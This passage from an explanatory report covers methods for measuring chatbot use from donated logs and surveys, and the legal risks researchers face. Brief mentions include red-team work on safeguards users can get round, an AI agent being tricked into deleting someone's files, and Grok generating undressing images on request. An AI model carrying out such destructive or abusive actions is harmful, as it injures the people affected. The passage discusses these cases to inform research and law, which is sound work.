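The correction depends on knowing that 40% of users are under 30. Pew could weight its browsing panel because it wanted a figure for American adults, whom the census counts, but there is no census of ChatGPT users. A researcher who instead used the age mix of all adults, perhaps 20% of whom are under 30, would get 8%.

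A representative survey that asks people whether they use the product can supply users' age mix, and probably their mix by sex and education. It is less reliable for characteristics that people don't remember accurately, such as how many conversations they have had. It also needs to be large if only a small share of the public uses the product. Among the 300 donors recruited by Karnam and colleagues, 61% were men and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI knows exactly what share of its users pay, and how that share differs by country and amount of use, but an outsider has to estimate this.

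Even with perfect totals, weighting can't correct for a group that the study left out. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which was sensible for a study of how use changes over the years, but it left no lighter users in the sample to give extra weight to. There may be many such users. In the donation study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, which had no such minimum, the median donor had 60 conversations, so more than half of those donors would have been excluded under Karnam and colleagues' rule.

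Weighting also assumes that donors resemble the people in their age group who refused. If young people who confide in a chatbot are more willing to donate than other young people, both the 14% and the 11% are too high. Published measures of precision don't reveal this bias. In the example, the standard formula reduces the 1,000 donors to an effective sample of 857 because their weights are uneven. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this formula allows for the extra variance from weighting but not for the remaining selection bias. A study could therefore truthfully report an effective sample of 857 when Meng's formula, if anyone could apply it, would give 40.

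### Modelling the decision to donate

Zhang and colleagues knew more than most about the people who refused, because all 1,131 participants had answered the survey and only 237 of them donated chats. To correct for the difference they used a selection model devised by the economist James Heckman, which has two equations. One describes who donates:

a person donates if *a* + *b* × (characteristics) + *u* > 0.

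The other describes the outcome:

well-being = *c* + *d* × (share of chats about companionship) + (effects of other characteristics) + *e*.

The term *u* stands for unmeasured reasons to donate, and *e* for unmeasured influences on well-being. If unhappy people are more inclined to donate for reasons the survey missed, *u* and *e* are correlated, and the average of *e* among donors is no longer zero. Heckman showed that if the two follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions, then

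average of *e* among donors = (correlation of *u* and *e*) × (standard deviation of *e*) × λ.

The quantity λ is calculated from each person's predicted chance of donating. It is 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance and 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance, because a person who donated despite a low predicted chance probably had a strong unmeasured reason. With a correlation of −0.3 and a standard deviation of one point, donors with a 20% chance would score 0.42 points lower than their characteristics suggest, and donors with a 50% chance would score 0.24 points lower. Adding λ to the second equation removes this shortfall from the estimate of *d*.

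The method works best when something affects donation but not the outcome. A randomly varied payment would work, because offering people $30 instead of $10 makes them more likely to donate without changing how happy they were beforehand. Zhang and colleagues offered everyone the same $20. The four variables in their donation equation (length of time on Character.AI, gender, age and relationship status) also appear in their equation for well-being. Only the curve of λ then distinguishes the effect of selection from the ordinary effects of age or being single. That curve comes from assuming a normal distribution, which nobody can check for people who did not donate.

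The results show signs of this weakness. The constant *c* has a 95% interval from 4.31 to 4.83 in the model fitted to the whole survey, but from 0.61 to 6.71 in the model for donated chats. The interval is nearly 12 times as wide, while the smaller number of donors would by itself make it only about twice as wide. The donation equation also omits how much people told the chatbot about themselves and how intensively they used it, although a separate regression in the paper found that both predicted donation. (The text of the supplement says that intensive users donated more, while its table shows that they donated less.)

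The paper's main finding doesn't depend on the correction. In the donated chats, a larger share of companionship was associated with lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.27, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.09). Two survey-based measures gave coefficients of −0.48 and −0.32 across all 1,131 respondents, including those who didn't donate. But the model corrects only for which respondents donated their chats. The respondents were paid workers on Prolific, and the paper has no equation relating them to the rest of Character.AI's users.

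### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The labelling errors that affect companies' own figures would remain even in a perfectly random sample, and they matter most for rare things. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of AI-written survey answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 1% of answers come from AI,

flagged share = 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2% = 0.90% + 1.98% ≈ 2.9%.

The detector nearly triples the true figure, and over two thirds of the answers it flags are human (1.98 / 2.88). Researchers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation:

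true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The estimated share of answers that came from AI is therefore (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. The algebra is the same as for estimating the AI share of a body of text from word frequencies, and the result is just as sensitive to the assumed rates. If the false-alarm rate is 1.5% instead of 2%, the same 2.88% implies that 1.6% of answers came from AI, and if it is 2.5%, the estimate falls to 0.4%. To measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, researchers need about 3,000 answers that they know people wrote unaided.

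They also need to measure detection and false-alarm rates, because the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI use is. Where 20% of answers come from AI, the same detector would be wrong about only 8% of those it flagged. A company or researcher who reports that "92% of flagged cases were correct" gives readers little idea of how the detector would perform on a group in which AI use is rare. Detection and false-alarm rates vary less from group to group, though they too can change when people write differently or use a newer model.

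### How often survey participants use AI

Research on AI use in online studies has all of these problems. Many social scientists recruit people through Prolific and worry that participants paste the questions into a chatbot. Published estimates of how often this happens range from 0% to 35%. Sehgal and colleagues measured it in several ways, so we can see where such differences come from.

In a July 2026 survey of 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada, 504 answered a direct question about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. Each person read two lists of three harmless statements, such as "My last study involved a video." A statement about having used AI to help complete a study was added to one of the lists at random.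 People reported only how many statements in each list were true. If the average count is 1.64 with the extra statement and 1.50 without it, then 14% of people must have counted it.

To get the logs, Sehgal and colleagues went back to people who had donated their ChatGPT histories in an earlier study and asked for their Prolific records too. They matched the chat histories to the Prolific records by time for 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. For each exchange with ChatGPT during a Prolific study, they used a model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

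| Method | Whom or what it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 Prolific workers | 11.3% had ever used AI on a study |
| List experiment | 1,996 Prolific workers | 14.2% had ever done so |
| Donated logs, by person | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once |
| Donated logs, by submission | 712,930 submissions by the same people | 1.00% involved help from ChatGPT |

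The last two rows are compatible because the 68.4% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of submissions. The 408 people averaged about 1,750 submissions each between December 2022 and February 2026, so someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years is included in the 68.4% but adds almost nothing to the 1%. Only 13.5% of the group had help on at least 2% of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions, and without them the share of submissions that were assisted falls to 0.40%.

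Both 68% and 11% are shares of people, so the gap between them needs more explanation. Part of the gap arises because the logs cover only weekly ChatGPT users, who made up 63.4% of the 500 survey participants asked about this later. If everyone else had never used ChatGPT on a study, and the donors were typical of weekly users, the share among all workers would be 0.634 × 68.4%, or 43%. Differences in ChatGPT use can't lower the share any further, and 43% is still three to four times what people reported.

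Most of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from the method. Shame does not seem to be the main reason, because the list experiment gave a figure only three points higher than the direct question, a difference that chance could explain. Even the top of the list experiment's interval is 18.7%. Forgetting is more plausible when the event was one study among 1,750, and a list experiment does not help people remember. Some people may also not count asking ChatGPT to translate a question as using AI to complete a study.

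Errors by the labelling model may account for some of it as well, because the model had many chances to misjudge each person and one wrong flag is enough to count someone as a user. If it wrongly flags 10% of unrelated exchanges, somebody who chatted only about unrelated matters during five studies has a 41% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9⁵). The 68.4% is therefore more sensitive to labelling errors than the 1.00%, in which one wrong flag adds only one submission in 712,930.

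The design also makes the 1.00% figure less vulnerable to false alarms than an estimate from a text detector. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged some 14,000 submissions in a set this size. Here the timing ruled out nearly all such errors, because only 12,564 submissions (1.76%) overlapped with any ChatGPT message. The rate could not exceed 1.76% even if every one of those messages had been a request for help. In a check of 100 overlapping submissions, the model agreed with one of the researchers on 88. The true rate would be about 0.8% if the disagreements were all false alarms and about 1.2% if they were all misses.

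The logs can miss chats that people deleted and help from other chatbots, which about three quarters of the donors used. If other services together provided as much help as ChatGPT did, and on different submissions, the rate would be 2%. But weekly users probably ask for help more often than other workers, which would make the rate among all workers lower. If the other workers never asked for help and completed as many studies each, the ChatGPT rate among all workers would be about 0.63%. This is weighting to a total, which was possible because Sehgal and colleagues could survey the population themselves.

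Almost all plausible adjustments leave the rate far below the upper end of the published range. Detector errors can explain an estimate of 3% when the true rate is 1%, but not an estimate of 35% unless the detector is very bad. The gap is probably due mainly to the choice of tasks. Higher estimates come from tasks that suit a chatbot, such as summarising scientific text, while the logs cover more than 127,000 studies of every kind. A researcher who runs a summarising task therefore can't assume that the 1% average applies to it.

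Researchers can't count on noticing AI assistance either. They approved and paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same share as for other submissions. This included all 60 assisted submissions in which the visible instructions banned AI and the researcher had made a decision on payment. Just over half of assisted submissions involved answers such as ratings or multiple choice, which Prolific's own detector doesn't cover. In 55% of them, ChatGPT had supplied an answer about something personal or subjective, such as the participant's attitudes. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

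### What 712,930 submissions are worth

If all the submissions were independent, the margin of error on the 1.00% would be about 0.02 points. Sehgal and colleagues instead resampled whole workers, and got an interval from 0.72% to 1.32%, or about 0.30 points either way. The number of independent submissions that would give that margin is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003² ≈ 4,200.

The design effect is therefore about 170 (712,930 / 4,200), far more than in the chatbot audits, because each person contributed so many submissions and a few people made most of them. The average person's 1,750 submissions carried about as much information as ten independent ones. Collecting another three years of records from the same 408 people would barely narrow the interval, whereas adding another 400 people would narrow it by nearly a third.

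The 4,200 accounts only for clustering. It is calculated as if the 408 people were a random draw, but they had agreed twice to hand over private records. Sehgal and colleagues found that, among the 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories, those who also shared their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not, with medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day. They could not make the same comparison with people who had refused to donate their chats.

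### OpenAI's categories and other people's chats

OpenAI's 2025 study comes closest to providing a known total for ChatGPT. It sorted use into fine categories, such as translation or tutoring, and published the definitions. *How2Everything* (2026), a paper on testing how well models give instructions, applies those definitions to two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations and, like WildChat, comes from a free public site, not a commercial app. The table combines the fine categories into the broader groups from *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) and shows three fine categories separately.

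| Type of use, by OpenAI's definitions | ChatGPT, from OpenAI | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 28.1% | 35.1% | 29.9% |
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 16.2% | 17.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care (part of practical guidance) | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

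The columns use the same definitions, so definitions can't explain why health is five times as common in OpenAI's figures as in WildChat. The period can explain some of the other gaps. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use over the time OpenAI studied, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. WildChat's 35% for writing lies within that range, and its conversations go back to April 2023, so the age of the data may account for the whole difference. Its 9.9% for seeking information is lower than any figure OpenAI found. That gap, like the one for health, must come largely from who used the free site and what they used it for, and people seem to avoid asking about their symptoms on a site that publishes their chats.

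Donated histories should be closer to OpenAI's figures, since they come from the same product, but their share for health is too high rather than too low. Karnam and colleagues put 10.1% of donated conversations under health, nearly twice OpenAI's 5.7%, though they used their own list of topics. They also found that health conversations were 33% more common with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. Raising OpenAI's figure by 33% would bring it only to 7.6%, so a later period explains at most part of the gap. The rest comes from differences in how conversations were labelled, who donated them, or both.

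Labels alone can produce a difference of this size. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used software to group their donated conversations by similarity, without fixed categories. In Brazil, the largest health group held 9.2% of conversations. When they combined all groups whose names matched health-related keywords, the share nearly doubled to 17.3%, although the underlying conversations were the same.

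Using the same categories removes much of the disagreement. When the same donated chats were sorted into OpenAI's categories, they showed only slightly more writing and information-seeking and slightly less technical help than OpenAI's figures. The donors were online gig workers, who are very different from ChatGPT's users as a whole, so the broad mix of topics doesn't appear to depend much on who is sampled.

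Work made up 18.5% of conversations in the Indian part of the sample, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global figures. Labelling errors probably don't explain the gap, because the classifier's most common mistake was to label personal conversations as work, which would raise the donors' share of work conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reasonably attribute the gap to the donors' youth and the number of students among them, but Indian users in general may also differ from the global average.

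Even a large donated collection could badly misestimate a rare use such as role play. If OpenAI's 0.4% figure for role play is right, and Karnam and colleagues meant the same thing by their 6.4%, their error is 6 points. A random sample of *n* conversations has a typical error of √(0.004 × 0.996 / *n*), which equals 6 points when *n* is about 1. The 138,000 donated conversations would then estimate the share of role play about as accurately as one conversation picked at random. But the two labels probably don't mean the same thing, which could account for part of the gap.

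Outsiders could narrow down the cause of the gap without OpenAI's help. They could apply OpenAI's published instructions to the donated chats of Karnam and colleagues, keep only the months that OpenAI studied, and count messages wherever OpenAI did. Any gap that remained would come from the donors. People would also have to read a random sample of the conversations, including those the classifier had not labelled as role play, because two studies that share OpenAI's instructions and use its models may agree only because they make the same mistakes.

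## Legal risks for researchers

Scripted accounts, scraping and some browser extensions break many companies' terms of service, and a few ways of collecting data may also break the law. The leading cases concern social networks, job sites and search engines, so lawyers advising chatbot researchers have to argue by analogy.

### Terms of service

In California, where many of these companies have their headquarters, a company can win damages for breach of contract only if it shows that the breach caused it a loss. X failed to show this when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later counted Grok's images. The Center had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech and disinformation. X accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*) and wanted compensation for lost advertising.

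But the advertisers had left because of what the Center published, and they would presumably have left even if volunteers had copied the posts by hand. A company that wants damages for harm to its reputation normally has to sue for defamation and prove the statements false, which X had not tried to do. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Civil liberties groups had warned the court against letting companies use contract claims in this way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

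X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges sounded sceptical at the hearing. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling has been reported since.

Even if the Center wins, a company could still sue a scraper for the cost of serving its requests. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) puts the recoverable damages at or near zero, unless the research seriously damages the website. X tried to raise that figure in November 2024 by adding a clause to its terms that charges $15,000 per million posts to anyone who views more than a million in a day. Courts enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate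 of the loss. Bouchaud's 70,000 images and posts about Grok would have been far below the threshold.

A researcher who never agreed to a website's terms may not be bound by them. Meta sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, and lost in January 2024 because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. X lost a similar suit that May, partly on copyright grounds, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reports. Users own the copyright in their posts, and the judge would not let X use contract law to give itself similar control over copying.

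These rulings help people who collect Grok's public replies or shared chat links. They do little for anyone running scripted accounts, because opening an account usually means accepting the terms. It is less clear whether they help auditors who test a chatbot without logging in, because many companies say that merely using the service counts as agreement. Whether a court accepts that depends largely on how clearly the company displayed its terms.

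AI companies' terms also restrict what people may ask their models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most types of sensitive flaw, such as safeguards that users can get round. After an artist showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted pictures, the company repeatedly suspended his account. It also updated its terms to threaten legal action against users whose knowing infringement costs it money.

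Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, and a lawyer may properly advise a client to do it, though not to break the criminal law. Xiao and colleagues suggest considering whether a contract's terms are enforceable, whether the company is likely to enforce them, and whether the result is worth the consequences.

### Computer-misuse law

For years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might be a crime in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who use a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing an AI service in a way its terms forbid could violate the Act.

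Christian Sandvig, who had helped classify the designs of algorithm audits, and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court without waiting to be prosecuted. They wanted to use false profiles to test job sites for discrimination. At an early stage of the case, a federal court in Washington, DC, found that they had a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities", as Xiao and colleagues recount. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the court ruled that breaking a site's terms in this way was not a crime under the act, but other courts don't have to follow that decision.

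The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a number plate in exchange for money, using a database he was allowed to search for his work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse the parts they may enter. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier such as a password can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a written policy can too.

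In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered whether hiQ, a data company, could keep scraping public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably did not apply, because anyone could open the pages. But the trial court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by using false accounts, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. Researchers who cite the case as permission to scrape often leave out this outcome.

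Most chatbots require a login, which makes the legal position less clear. A researcher who uses their own account to ask questions the company forbids resembles the police sergeant in *Van Buren*, because the company has given them access. The risk is greater if the company closes the account and the researcher opens another. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a violation after a company kept collecting data from Facebook despite a written demand to stop and a technical block. The court held that permission from the users whose accounts Power Ventures entered was not enough. A research team that asked donors for their passwords and collected the chats itself would run the same risk if the company objected. Using an export file avoids this risk because the donor requests the file. CDT wants lawmakers to protect tools that collect usage data with the user's consent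 but without the company's.

A separate rule in the act prohibits causing damage without authorisation. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Tricking an AI agent into deleting someone's files might count as damage, but asking a chatbot about an election does not.

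The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the act. Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A study of biased or dangerous replies may have little to do with security. The policy also does not stop companies from suing.

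A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right when the person gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Opening a public page does not fit that description. Member states can pass stricter laws, so a team needs to check the law in its own country.

### False identities and fraud

Xiao and colleagues became interested in fraud law while planning a study of systems that check users' ages. They had dealt with unauthorised access, but the study still required them to give the systems false information, sometimes with identity documents.

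The broadest US federal offence is wire fraud. A prosecutor has to show a deception that mattered to the victim, an intent to defraud, electronic communication across state lines, and a loss of money or property that would follow if the scheme succeeded. The researcher does not have to profit from that loss. The Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, so learning a company's secrets through a false account might count as causing such a loss.

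Researchers might test child protections using an account with a 14-year-old's birth date. The deception matters to the company because it changes how the product treats the user. But it is hard to see what property the company loses when its chatbot replies as it would to any 14-year-old. The researchers could also cite a 1995 appeal over television reporters who had sent people posing as patients into an eye clinic. The court rejected the fraud claim, finding that the only scheme was to expose bad practices.

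False identity documents are a greater danger, because some laws punish making or using the document itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest learning from film prop makers, who produce items that look convincing only in one shot, and collecting and destroying the documents after use. They also point out that the risk is more serious for some people than for others, since a fraud conviction might force a graduate student on a visa to leave the country, a consequence a tenured professor would not face.

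### Technical locks and copyright

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Longpre and colleagues mention a petition to exempt research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian refused it in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The refusal doesn't make the research illegal, and it is far from clear that a cleverly worded prompt legally counts as bypassing an access control. But researchers are left without a definite answer until at least the next round of exemptions, due in 2027.

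Companies have begun to use section 1201 against scrapers of public pages. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which gives a small test to the browser sending each unfamiliar query. Ordinary browsers pass without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail. Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, for bypassing SearchGuard.

PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed Google's claims on July 20, 2026. The judge permanently dismissed the claims about results pages that contain no copyrighted material, because SearchGuard was not protecting a copyrighted work on those pages. For pages that include licensed pictures, Google had not shown that the pictures' owners had authorised SearchGuard, and the judge gave it 21 days to try again.

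Reddit, whose posts appear in Google's results, had sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity in New York over the same lock, SearchGuard. The judge there let two of Reddit's three claims under section 1201 go ahead, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi argued that a lock can't control access to pages that anyone can open. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses face recognition to admit only residents. Reddit had also described its agreements with Google in detail, which Google had not done with its own licences. Both rulings came before any trial, and neither court has to follow the other.

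The New York decision matters to anyone who pays a scraping service. The court found it plausible that Perplexity had itself got round the lock, although SerpApi had built the tool, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. Pew's study of AI summaries also used a scraping service, to repeat 68,879 Google searches in April 2025. Google had asked for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated every repeated search as such an act, the total would come to between

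68,879 × $200 ≈ $13.8 million and 68,879 × $2,500 ≈ $172 million.

No court has applied the New York reasoning to a researcher, and the service may not have had to get past SearchGuard. Judges can also waive the damages for a non-profit educational institution that had no reason to know it was breaking the law. But a university lawyer who compares the two rulings may well advise against a project of that size.

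EU law is more favourable to research organisations. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets universities and other non-commercial research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and contracts can't override that right. In 2024 a court in Hamburg applied Germany's version to LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photograph while building a public collection of images and captions. Journalists and companies must rely on Article 4, which lets rights holders opt out.

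The exception allows a team to copy material for analysis but not to publish the whole collection. It also applies only to material protected by copyright or the EU's database right, and much AI-generated text may have no such protection. Even without that protection, the owner of a database can restrict its use by contract, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 in a dispute over Ryanair's flight data. A chatbot company could try to apply the same reasoning to its outputs.

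### What a European team must do before collecting chat logs

The text-mining exception does not affect data protection law. The GDPR applies to a team based in the EU wherever its donors live, so a French university that collects chats in Brazil has to comply, starting before the first file arrives.

1. It decides which institution is the controller, the body legally responsible for the data, and consults that institution's data protection officer.
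2. It chooses a legal basis under Article 6. Donors can consent, and a public university can often rely on its public task instead. A private body would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, weighed against those of the people in the data.
3. It finds a second ground under Article 9 for sensitive data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sex life. For donors this is usually explicit consent.
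4. It writes an impact assessment under Article 35, because sensitive data on this scale carry a high risk. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the team has to consult the data protection authority.
5. It tells donors who will read the chats, for what purpose and for how long, and how to withdraw.
6. It signs a contract with any company that processes the chats for it, including the supplier of the model that labels them. If that company is outside the EU, the team also needs a legal ground for the transfer. Running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both tasks.
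7. It plans how to remove details it doesn't need, restrict access, and delete the files.

A team can't avoid the third step by asking donors only for harmless chats, because a chat history covering three years will almost always contain something sensitive. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the stricter rule when someone collects the data in bulk without separating out the sensitive items.

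The hardest problem with data donation is that donated chats often describe relatives and friends, and donors can't consent on their behalf. CDT wrote in 2024 that data donation raises few privacy concerns, but that is true only for donors who understand what they are sharing. If a chat describes a sister's illness, the team needs a ground under Article 9 of the GDPR that doesn't depend on consent. Article 9 has one for research, but it must be based on EU or national law. Germany, for example, allows such processing when the interest in the research considerably outweighs the person's interests. The same study may therefore be easier to justify in one member state than in another.

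The team would also normally have to inform the sister. Article 14 waives this duty when informing people would take disproportionate effort, as it would with thousands of people whom donors mention only by first name. The team then has to protect them in other ways, for instance by publishing a notice about the study and removing names inside the donor's browser, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did.

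Scraping raises the same questions, but there are no donors to ask. The GDPR relaxes its rule on sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. That may cover someone's posts about their own depression, but it does not cover the image Grok produces when a stranger asks it to undress a woman in a photo. People may also change their minds about what they have made public. One harm the New York court took seriously was that scraping undermines Reddit's delete button, which helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

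The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. University ethics boards there review studies with human participants, and many academics assume the board has also dealt with the legal questions, according to Xiao and colleagues, who advise researchers to consider law and ethics separately.

### Closed accounts and costly lawsuits

Companies can often stop a study without a court judgment. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. A commission official replied publicly that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for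 good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch had about 1,500 volunteers running a similar tool on Instagram and found that posts showing bare skin reached more people. It ended the project in July 2021 after a meeting at which, by its account, Facebook threatened "more formal engagement". Facebook said the tool broke its terms and the GDPR, and denied threatening to sue. AlgorithmWatch said it could not risk a lawsuit against a company with Facebook's resources. No court decided whether either tool was lawful.

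AI companies have more power over researchers than Facebook had, because researchers often can't observe anything without an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how many of the suspensions were justified. They also warn that researchers who are unsure how a company will react have a reason to choose safer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images.

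A lawsuit can ruin even a defendant who might win. X has sued Media Matters in several countries after the American watchdog group reported adverts appearing beside extremist posts. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit overturned an order that had blocked the suits in Ireland and Singapore, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to seek the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025), the group says the dispute has cost it millions of dollars.

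### The US visa bans

Governments can put pressure on researchers too. Judge James Boasberg's ruling in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes a policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025. The policy allowed the State Department to refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of Americans. The examples in the department's memo were mostly government actions, such as threats of arrest and fines on platforms. By December, the department had sent a cable instructing consular staff to look for visa applicants who had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation or online safety.

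On December 23, 2025, shortly after the EU had fined X under the Digital Services Act, Rubio barred five people from the country. He said they had led efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress" views they opposed. They were

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law;
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate;
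- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites by their risk of disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. Ahmed sued separately, and on December 25 a court in New York temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

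Researchers founded the Coalition for Independent Technology Research after Facebook's action against the Ad Observatory, and it has about 500 members in 47 countries. In March 2026, the coalition challenged the whole policy. The government argued that it was targeting people who help foreign states censor Americans, that such help is conduct, not speech, and that courts should defer to it on immigration.

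On July 14, 2026, Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating by viewpoint, since people who called for less moderation faced no comparable threat. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the US, but the government had not tied any of the private researchers and campaigners to such power. Its stated reasons for acting against them included research reports, advocacy to advertisers and even a petition for researchers' access to platform data.

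The suspension does not settle whether any of the five may enter or stay, because the court did not review individual decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing over what the order covers. The Coalition says that by then the policy had led it to suspend in-person events in the US and had led some foreign members to narrow their research or stop speaking publicly. A researcher with a US visa might reasonably stay cautious until the case ends.

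### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to legal action or account bans. Longpre and colleagues proposed two that AI companies could adopt voluntarily, one legal and one technical. A company that adopted the legal one would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claims against them for bypassing technical locks, and waive any conflicting terms of service. A company that adopted the technical one would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, arrange independent review of applications for access, and offer an appeal when it suspends someone.

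In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep details confidential for an agreed period (usually up to 90 days), avoid harming users and stop testing if they came across other people's data. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion under their policies at the time.

Some companies offer part of this. In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had protections for traditional security research, and OpenAI extended its protections to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, published a standard promise for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms, and supports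 them if third parties take action against them. HackerOne's announcement did not name any adopters. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control over outside testing. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers in its disclosure policy to take only the steps needed to prove that a flaw exists and to coordinate with the company before disclosing it publicly.

These promises are designed for people who find faults in a model, and they fit studies of its effects on society less well. A group that discovers a chatbot giving the wrong election date can't usefully wait 90 days if the vote is in three weeks. Counting how often a chatbot flatters its users may not count as a search for a vulnerability. Scraping another company's site for posts about a chatbot falls outside the HackerOne promise, which covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls.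 No company can waive the criminal law, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime even for testers.

There are serious privacy objections to a broad safe harbour. Facebook's best argument against unauthorised collection was the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users from an academic's personality quiz app. Most of those people had never used the app, and their data was passed on under the cover of research. A safe harbour that protected anyone with a university address would invite similar abuse of chat logs. The proposal by Longpre and colleagues avoids most of this danger because it covers tests of the model and forbids the deliberate use of other people's data, but a version that covered scraping would need much stronger privacy rules.

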